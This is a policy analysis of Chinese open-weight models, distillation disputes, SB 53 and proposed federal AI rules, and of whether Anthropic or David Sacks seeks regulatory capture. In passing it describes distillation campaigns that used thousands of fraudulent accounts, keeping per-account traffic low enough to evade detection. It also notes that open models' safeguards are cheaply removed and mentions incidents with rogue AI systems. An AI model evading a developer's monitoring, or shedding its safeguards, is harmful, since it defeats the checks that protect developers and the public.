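A startup that uses a closed model such as Claude pays the developer's price for every request. With an open-weight model, it pays only for computing and can choose among companies that host it. According to USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the congressional commission on economic and security relations with China, Chinese laboratories charge far less than foreign competitors for their best products. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI* (2026) puts their models at about 90 per cent of an American model's capability.

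A model that is free to download can still be expensive to run. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, so a company would need about eight chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the model. At $3 per chip-hour, those chips would cost about $210,000 a year. A startup with few users would do better to pay a hosting company per request.

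Startups also value the control that open-weight models give them. When an export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026, companies that had built on it had to find another model. The Next Web called the order the first export control aimed at specific AI models instead of chips. Nobody can remotely switch off a copy that a startup keeps on its own servers. The startup can also train that copy further on its own data, which may make it better at one job than a larger general model. Thinking Machines Lab, a startup led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released a tool for this kind of training in 2025. The Wire China (2025) reported that the tool worked with eight of Alibaba's Qwen models.

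Chinese models overtook American ones in February 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models. By July they were handling more than four times as many tokens, as Cheng reports in *China's cheap AI flood* (2026). These figures overstate Chinese models' share of the whole market because they exclude companies that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. And if a Chinese token cost a tenth as much as an American one, four times as many tokens would bring in only 40 per cent as much revenue.

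House chairmen John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino published the most detailed evidence on individual companies in a joint report on 20 November 2026. Their committees, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China, had obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives some of the figures. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on American servers, and one of them handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and it estimated that replacing one model could take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer.

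Airbnb and DoorDash are too big to count as startups, and they may not depend much on these models. Cheng notes that Airbnb told CNBC its AI ran mainly on American models and its use of Chinese ones was "limited". Anysphere is a better example because it is younger and its main product competes with Claude Code.

### Sacks's argument

Kimi K3 alarmed Silicon Valley by nearly matching the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, said Moonshot had made Kimi K3 by distilling Fable 5, or training on its outputs. He called this a breach of Anthropic's terms of service, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, mtslive reported in *Open Source Wars*. Nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies, including Y Combinator, asked the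 government not to block access to the models.

Sacks took the companies' side on the *All-In* podcast. Benzinga's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) summarises his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, Americans can legally download them, modify them and run them without sending any data to China. By then it is "not a Chinese model anymore".
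2. American startups already do this. Sacks said that Thinking Machines and Cursor had both started from an earlier model, Kimi K2.5, and trained it further on their own data.
3. If officials treat Chinese models as the product of stolen intellectual property, they also taint what American startups have built on them. Developers would then avoid open models, which would put "a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI.
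4. Anthropic would gain, because it does not want the competition.

Sacks also denied that distillation is theft. He said that stealing a model's weights would be theft, but that learning from its outputs is different. He added that OpenAI and Anthropic themselves defend training on other people's published work. In his view, a company worried about distillation should improve its safeguards and enforce its terms of service.

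He is right that an official finding of theft could hurt startups that had copied nothing, but an accusation from Anthropic alone probably would not. Anthropic's terms bind its customers, and a startup does not break them by downloading Kimi. American copyright law generally does not protect machine-generated text with no human author, so Anthropic would also struggle to sue over copied outputs. It could try a trade-secret claim, but that would be hard to win because it sells those outputs to the public.

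Some kinds of sanctions are a more serious threat. Bessent's threats included the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to the foreign companies on it. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, is already on that list, but anyone can still download its newest model. Treasury sanctions can forbid Americans to deal with a company at all, and a cautious startup might then stop using that company's models even if it was unclear whether the ban covered downloads.

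Sacks called the accusations of copying unproven. Caixin Global (2026) reported that in September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency jointly accused six Chinese developers, including Moonshot and Alibaba, of extracting "billions of tokens" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. No court has tested the accusations, but three federal agencies now support Anthropic's complaint.

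### What Anthropic has asked for

In June 2026 Anthropic told the Senate Banking Committee that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to run 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in 44 days. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy human customer could match, so Anthropic would have had trouble spotting the copying from any single account.

Amodei set out the company's position on open models on 27 July, in a post on Anthropic's website. He wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but would not make anyone safer, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the ones launching attacks. He asked for three other measures:

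- an end to sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, with action against smuggling;
- a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations";
- mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He praised industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities.

In his August post on X, Amodei said he wanted rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks, Kahn reports.

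Anthropic accused Chinese developers of copying and asked for action against them. Sacks inferred that this action would also hurt American users of their models, and that Anthropic wanted it to. Anthropic's proposals don't support the second inference, but the first is reasonable. Amodei did not specify how the government should punish distillation. If it imposed Treasury sanctions on Moonshot, startups could lose access to Kimi even though nobody had called the policy a ban.

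Amodei accepts that the tests he proposes would have to be global to work, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would need to take part. He also did not explain what would happen to an American startup using a capable Chinese model that nobody had tested. The tests could be harder for open models to pass. Anthropic can monitor how people use Claude and block dangerous requests, while the developer of an open model loses that control when it publishes the weights.

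Anthropic's June Framework proposes a milder measure against copying, which would create channels for large developers to report distillation attacks to the government and to one another. The measure would place no duty on a startup that uses an open model. It could hurt an American startup that trained a small model on Claude's answers without permission, or only seemed to, because a single report could reach all of its main suppliers. Anthropic did not propose a way for the startup to contest the report.

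Critics also cite Anthropic's refusal to sign a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the effort. Google and OpenAI signed although they also depend on closed models, leaving Anthropic the only frontier lab to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Amodei agreed with much of the letter but disputed its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and help defenders more than attackers. He feared that in biology an attacker might quickly make a virus that would take years to defend against. His refusal is weak evidence that he wants restrictions. Nvidia also had its own interest in the letter, since customers run open models on its chips.

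### Does the original training run count?

This question matters only to startups that train a downloaded model further. On the natural reading of SB 53, only the computing a startup does itself counts toward making it a frontier developer, but a strict reading also counts the computing used to train the original model.

Suppose a startup uses 10^23 FLOP to adapt a model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. On the natural reading, only the startup's own compute counts, which is a thousandth of California's threshold, so it has no duties. The strict reading also counts the original training compute, which brings the total to twice the threshold, so even a very small startup must publish a short transparency report.

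Many popular open models are probably too small for this to matter in California. Kimi K3 consists mostly of 896 "experts", separate blocks of parameters, and uses 16 of them for each token. That makes about 50 billion active parameters. At six operations per parameter per token, training on 30 trillion tokens would take:

6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

The number of tokens is a guess, and the calculation leaves out shared parameters and later stages of training. Even at five times this figure, Kimi K3 would be below California's threshold. But it could easily be above the 10^25 FLOP threshold in Anthropic's proposal.

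Anthropic's Framework applies to models "requiring" more than 10^25 FLOP and has no such counting rule. That wording could be read to count the whole original training run towards a startup's version of Kimi K3, even if the startup had added only 1 per cent more compute. Hashim does not discuss this question in his critique of the leaked draft bill. If the bill keeps the Framework's wording, regulators or courts would have to decide whether the original run counts.

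The table shows what depends on their answer. Both companies make small changes to a downloaded model that took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and each spends less than $1 billion a year on AI research.

| Company | Duties under SB 53, on either reading | Under the Framework, counting only its own computing | Under the Framework, counting the original run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup with $30 million in AI revenue | None | None | None |
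| Maker of a programming tool with $700 million in AI revenue | None | None | All |

The Framework's revenue or spending test protects the small startup whichever way the computing is counted. The programming company could face the full duties for adapting a model it didn't train from scratch, and Anthropic could remove that risk by adding one sentence to its proposal. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines take a middle course. A company that modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model of Kimi K3's estimated size, that threshold would be about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or roughly $3 million of computing on newer chips.

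### What losing these models would cost

The price gap between open and closed models varies with the model and the task, so the table below shows results for three different gaps. It assumes that a startup with ten employees and a $2 million payroll spends $100,000 a year on Chinese models and has to move all of that work to a closed model.

| Price of the closed model | Extra cost per year | Share of payroll |
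|---|---|---|
| 2 times as high | $100,000 | 5% |
| 5 times as high | $400,000 | 20% |
| 10 times as high | $900,000 | 45% |

Even the lowest of these costs is about six times the $16,377 a year that California's privacy agency expected its rules to cost a small business. A startup that relies heavily on cheap models could therefore lose much more from a restriction on them than from the paperwork that most state AI laws require.

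The loss would probably be smaller than the table shows. A better model may need fewer attempts at each task, and the startup could drop its least valuable uses of AI or switch to an American open model. But the House chairmen concluded that the United States lacks an open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers want. Switching models would also add its own cost, which would be $200,000 if it took two engineers six months at $200,000 a year each.

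Anthropic would receive some of this extra spending, so it has a financial motive to want restrictions. Amodei acknowledges that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition.

### The security case for restrictions

The House chairmen compared Chinese models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers kept buying that equipment after Congress's intelligence committee warned against it, because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen argued that AI models would be harder to trace, since companies can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products. They also warned that a model's behaviour may differ in ways that ordinary tests miss. According to IANS, they accepted that running a model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. In the parts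 of the report it reviewed, Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no allegation that the three companies had broken any law.

Hacking is a separate danger. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer found that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

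The chairmen recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Hidden flaws in the models are a good reason for that, but a weaker reason to stop a startup from using Qwen to summarise customer complaints. The risk of criminals using the models to hack is no reason to restrict startups, because criminals can download the weights regardless of what American businesses do.

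Startups could lose access to the best Chinese models even if the US government does nothing. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging Chinese plan to release basic models freely, review frontier models for security and keep the most sensitive ones within China. Some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

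## Is regulatory capture the right description?

"Regulatory capture" is a poor description of the state laws Anthropic supported. It fits the federal bill that Anthropic drafted in 2026 somewhat better, but that bill would have protected Anthropic mainly from the government, whereas Sacks accuses the company of seeking protection from startups. Sacks also has a financial stake in AI regulation, so the same questions about self-interest apply to him.

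*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as industry influence producing a policy that goes against the public interest. Lobbying for a law that serves the public interest is therefore not capture. Congress has not passed Anthropic's draft, so on this definition the draft is at most an attempt at capture. The definition is also hard to apply, because people disagree about what the public interest is. The AI policy experts interviewed for the paper named 14 different goals for regulation.

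### Does Anthropic want to keep newcomers out?

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for that industry's benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although people now associate the idea with it.

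Stigler started from the fact that governments, unlike companies, can force people to do things. An industry can use that power to get subsidies, limit new competitors, hold back substitute products (butter makers would like to suppress margarine) or fix prices. He thought a powerful industry would usually prefer limits on new competitors to subsidies, because newcomers would claim a share of the subsidies. For example, the board that regulated American airlines had not allowed a new major airline since its creation in 1938.

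He tested the theory on the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take business from the railways. Trucks competed best on short hauls, so he expected stricter limits where rail journeys were short, and looser ones where many farmers owned trucks or the roads were good. The results fitted his predictions, and the three factors explained about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

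If Stigler is right, Anthropic should want AI developers to need a licence, or something that works like one. The state frontier laws require neither. Amodei came closer to proposing one in his June 2026 essay, which used aviation regulation as a template, but neither the Framework nor the draft bill would require a company to get permission before releasing a model. Sacks's concern about an industry body like FINRA is more serious. In early 2024, none of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed thought AI companies were trying to shape the regulating institutions, but a body that relied on the largest developers for expertise would give them a chance to do so.

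The exemptions for startups count against Sacks, but they are consistent with Stigler's theory. He expected small companies to have more influence in politics than in the market. When the government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of the oil they processed, and the largest got 3.8 per cent. Legislators might likewise have insisted on exempting startups regardless of what Anthropic wanted. But Anthropic itself asked for startups to be exempt, although California's exemption was more generous than the revenue threshold Anthropic had suggested.

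Anthropic's position on China fits the theory better than anything in SB 53. Stigler treated tariffs as a variant of entry control, and a ban on selling advanced chips to Chinese laboratories would similarly hold back foreign competitors, including those whose cheap open-weight models compete with Claude. There is a serious security case for such a ban, but it would still benefit Anthropic and could also hurt American startups that use the Chinese models.

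A ProMarket article for the fiftieth anniversary of Stigler's theory listed five weaknesses in the theory, the first being overclaiming. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that large technology companies have often exploited existing rules instead of seeking new barriers to entry. The paper opposes a central AI regulator, so it has no reason to play down the danger of capture.

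Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises another qualification, made by the economist Sam Peltzman, that rules which favour large companies may still do more good than harm. Large drug companies can meet the cost of proving that a medicine is safe far more easily than small ones, and the American banking reforms of 2010 led many small banks to leave the market. In March 2026, Sacks described a permission system as regulatory capture because big companies could cope with it better, but he did not mention that it might still do more good than harm.

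### Do the rules cost Anthropic less than its rivals?

A company can also gain from regulation without keeping anyone out. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) showed how a dominant company profits when its competitors' costs rise sufficiently more than its own. The competitors sell less, so the company can raise its price or take some of their customers. Unlike a price war, this doesn't require losing money first. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the company almost nothing.

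In their model, the strategy pays if the price at which the dominant company can sell its existing output rises by more than its own average cost:

Δp > ΔAC, where Δp = ΔMC / (1 + ε / (η × (1 − σ)))

ΔMC is the increase in the smaller rivals' cost of producing one more unit, and σ is the dominant company's market share. When the price rises by 1 per cent, customers buy ε per cent less and the smaller rivals produce η per cent more. If σ = 0.5, ε = 1 and η = 2, the price rises by half of the rivals' extra cost. A rule that cost the dominant company $1 per unit would then have to cost its rivals more than $2 per unit for the price to rise by more than the dominant company's extra cost.

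SB 53 does not meet this test in the case of startups. An exempt company pays only to check that it is exempt, so the increase in its marginal cost (ΔMC) is close to zero and Anthropic gains nothing at the company's expense.

SB 53 could give Anthropic an advantage over other large developers. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that big companies may want the law to require what they already do, because they avoid new spending while their competitors have to catch up. This description fits Anthropic well, since it already published most of what SB 53 requires. But eleven other developers had also published safety policies by December 2025, which limits how much the law could force them to change.

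The draft bill would do more to raise rivals' costs, because it adds outside evaluators and security duties. If compliance cost $5 million a year, that would be 0.7 per cent of revenue for a company with $700 million in sales and a far smaller share for Anthropic. Most of that cost would be fixed, so it wouldn't make each additional customer more expensive to serve or raise prices much. Salop and Scheffman note that a large enough rise in average costs can drive some companies out of the market and discourage others from entering. A cost of 0.7 per cent of revenue is probably too small to do that, but an expensive security programme might be enough.

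They also show that an industry that newcomers cannot easily enter may profit from a cost that falls equally on all its companies, provided that customers are not very sensitive to price. The same could apply to Anthropic's proposal to slow AI development, because if the leading companies all slowed down together, each could spend less on development without falling behind the others. Sacks made a similar point in September 2026 when he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of wanting to form a cartel. That objection does not depend on harm to startups, and a slowdown that bound only the leading companies might even help startups. The harm would fall on customers, who would wait longer for better models.

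### Whose standards became law?

No state has put Anthropic's people in charge of enforcement, but the company has had more success in influencing standards. Experts in 15 of the 17 interviews conducted by Wei and colleagues said that AI companies influence policy by setting the agenda. The researchers cite Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety policy published in 2023, as one example. SB 53 similarly requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety policy. But each developer decides what its policy contains, so the law copies Anthropic's method without requiring other companies to take the same precautions. Wei and colleagues also caution that such agenda-setting is not always harmful.

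Only three of the 17 interviews touched on using AI policy to affect competition. One expert thought AI companies were not yet trying to build barriers because they had not successfully commercialised their products. Another said regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run cost a billion dollars. Both reasons are weaker now that Anthropic sells tens of billions of dollars of AI a year and a training run costing far less than a billion dollars can cross the compute threshold the company proposed. The interviews are still useful evidence of how companies influence policy, but their account of why a company might want to exclude competitors is out of date.

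### Can Anthropic be sincere and still gain?

*Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how people with very different motives come to support the same rule. Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, had reviewed proposed regulations in an earlier government job, expecting to teach the regulators some economics. He was surprised to find that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules, and that some were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of them.

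Yandle's example is a law that closes bars on Sundays. Baptists support it on moral grounds, and bootleggers because they can sell more illegal alcohol when the bars are shut. He thought such alliances worked best when the public was already worried about a problem, because a rule could then protect an industry while appearing to serve only the public.

In Sacks's account, the safety groups would be the Baptists, who support regulation on principle, and Anthropic would be the bootlegger, who profits from it. The alliance behind SB 53 seems to fit, because the advocacy group Encode sponsored the bill and Anthropic endorsed it. But nobody has shown that SB 53 moved any customers from startups to Anthropic. Anthropic is also partly a Baptist if Albergotti was right that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking" their concern.

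Anthropic's defenders can cite restrictions it has placed on itself. It held Mythos Preview back from general release, and it has promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own research. If McCandlish's figures are right, its proposed compute threshold would also cover more of its own models than California's does. These choices are good evidence that its motives are not purely commercial, but weaker evidence about the effects of its agenda. A company that already takes a precaution loses little when the law makes it compulsory, and gains if its rivals then have to take it too.

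### The opposite criticism

In October 2026 the safety advocates turned against Anthropic's draft bill. Hashim wrote that it read like "Anthropic's business interests winning out over its purported safety concerns". He complained that the bill was too weak, whereas Sacks feared it would burden too many companies.

The advocates objected most to how hard the draft made it to block a dangerous model. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it told the court to consider the harm from blocking a model, but not the harm from leaving it in use. Stanciuc reports that the draft also barred any other agency or official from suspending a model. Hashim thought the bill would arguably make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law, because the government would have to win in court and states could no longer suspend a model.

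They also thought the bill was badly timed. Obernolte and Trahan had introduced their stronger FRONTIER Act in July, before a summer of incidents with rogue AI systems made tough rules more popular. Nat Purser of AVERI, quoted by Hashim, argued that if Congress overrides state safety laws, it should at least create a federal system that can change over time. But Hashim said Anthropic's draft had better provisions than FRONTIER on security, containment failures and automated AI research. Those provisions would cost Anthropic money, so they don't fit the idea that it wrote the bill only to protect its business.

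The way evaluators would be chosen gives the critics a stronger argument. A developer could not tie its evaluator's fee to the result, but an evaluator that wanted another contract would still have a reason to be lenient. The evaluator would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, but that requirement helps only if the evaluator is willing to identify the risk.

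Anthropic's Anthony Cimino answered the critics in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces and disputes:

- On preemption, Cimino said Anthropic had held since 2024 that Congress should override state safety laws only in return for a very strong federal standard. Some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that does not limit regulation, so a bill has to offer them something. Mowshowitz replied that the draft was not a very strong standard.
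- On blocking models, Cimino wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency but also to guard against abuse of a substantial power. He compared this to existing law on dangerous workplaces and chemicals. Mowshowitz objected that those are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He wanted the government to be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards, as it had with Fable 5, but through a formal procedure that the company could quickly challenge in court.
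- On the level of risk that would justify action, Cimino said Anthropic had copied the figures from California law. He accepted that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" them.

Cimino also said that the blocking power would not replace the government's national security powers or export controls. That is hard to reconcile with the clause barring other agencies from suspending a model, unless Anthropic meant to exempt export controls from that clause. His explanation of preemption is more convincing. He said the draft did not include everything Anthropic hoped to see in law, and a company trying to win votes in a divided Congress may propose less than it wants, but the concessions also suited Anthropic.

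Wei and colleagues count industry obtaining rules that are too weak and industry obtaining rules that shut out competitors as possible capture, because both can harm the public. The two charges involve different victims and need different evidence.

| | Sacks's charge | The safety advocates' charge |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic supposedly wants | Rules that newcomers cannot afford | Rules that leave Anthropic largely alone |
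| Who would lose | Startups and developers of open models | The public |
| Effect on a smaller developer covered by the bill | Higher costs | Lower costs than under a stricter bill |
| Evidence that would support it | Developers give up or stay small to avoid the rules | A lenient evaluator passes a dangerous model |

Both charges could be true if they apply to different parts of the bill. An expensive security requirement might deter a challenger, for example, while weak audits let Anthropic off lightly. But if the advocates are right that the audits are weak, startups have less reason to fear them, because an evaluation that is cheap and easy for Anthropic is also cheap and easy for a smaller company.

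Research on AI lobbying gives more support to the advocates' kind of worry. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared that industry would obtain weak rules or none. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) used a list of 27 patterns of corporate influence and identified 249 cases in 100 articles about the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. One of the two most common types was trying to control the narrative, especially by arguing that regulation stifles innovation. The count does not show whether that argument is wrong, and a sincere and accurate complaint about a bad law could fit the same pattern.

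Anthropic's draft bill is strong evidence that the company seeks influence, but whether that influence harms the public depends on what Congress does with the text. Some would treat the draft itself as proof of capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that lawmakers are especially vulnerable where technology changes quickly and a few rich companies know much more than the government. Lawmakers turn to those companies for expertise, and the companies have interests of their own. This describes frontier AI well. Cimino said congressional offices wanted to see how the Framework would look as a bill, which is a fairly common request.

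### Sacks's own interests

Sacks had more direct power over AI policy than Anthropic when he made his accusation, and he kept large investments in the industry. He had sold his holdings in Amazon, Meta and xAI, but he and his firm, Craft Ventures, still had more than 400 investments in technology companies tied to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). Gizmodo's *438 Reasons to Doubt That David Sacks Should Work* cites a *New York Times* count of 438 companies and notes that some only present themselves as AI companies. Fortune (2025) reported that the *Times* concluded Sacks "has positioned himself to personally benefit" from his government role.

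Officials normally risk prosecution if they work on matters that affect their own investments, but the White House gave Sacks ethics waivers. The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar* quotes a March 2025 waiver covering cryptocurrency. In a September 2025 letter, Senator Warren's office (2025) said the White House had also waived the restrictions for his AI investments. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a pardon in advance. In an NPR report carried by Alabama Public Radio (2025), she said they gave him "carte blanche" over AI policy that could greatly affect his finances.

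Sacks denied that he was profiting from the job. On his podcast he said that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of holdings at substantial personal cost, and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and found no conflict in his firm's investments. He and Craft did sell more than $200 million in cryptocurrency holdings, at least $85 million of it his own, according to *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025). The ethics office's approval is less reassuring, because Trump had fired its Senate-confirmed director a month before the March waiver. Sacks also accused the *Times* of wilfully ignoring facts, and the paper said it remained confident in its reporting.

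Sacks's investments do give him a reason to want light rules. California's privacy agency expected its rules to cost a small business $16,377 a year. At that rate, 400 startups would pay about $6.6 million a year in total. If Craft owned an average of 10 per cent of each startup, which is only a guess, its share would be about $660,000 a year. That is a small sum for a billionaire. He would probably lose more if regulation made other investors less willing to fund those companies, as happened in Europe after its data-protection law.

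Other venture capitalists share this interest. Marc Andreessen wrote in November 2025 that "a 50-state patchwork is a startup killer", and his firm spent months lobbying for the executive order that Sacks helped to shape. Investors in many small companies learn what regulation costs those companies, so they can be well informed as well as biased. But they gain from light rules even when stricter ones would be better for the public.

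Sacks's venture capital firm, Craft, has personal links to a group that campaigns against AI regulation. Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*, found that two of the three directors of Innovation Council Action were Craft's president and its chief operating officer. The group had repeated Sacks's warnings about regulatory capture. Craft said that it was not a donor to the group or involved with it, and that its employees may serve on nonprofit boards in a personal capacity. The group had promised to spend $100 million on the 2026 midterm elections, but Hashim found no sign that it had given any money to political committees.

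An essay on the online forum LessWrong uses the term *reverse regulatory capture* for industry interests complaining of capture in order to defeat regulation. Wei and colleagues had similar doubts about companies whose accusations of capture seem self-serving, and cited Andreessen Horowitz as an example. The term fits Sacks's position, though that doesn't mean he is insincere.

Financial interests on either side don't settle who is right. Even Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist and a fierce opponent of Sacks's AI policy, told NPR that he was less troubled by Sacks's conflicts of interest than by his judgment. Sacks is right that 10^25 FLOP is a low threshold, regardless of any stake he has in startups, and Anthropic's profits don't change which companies SB 53 exempts.
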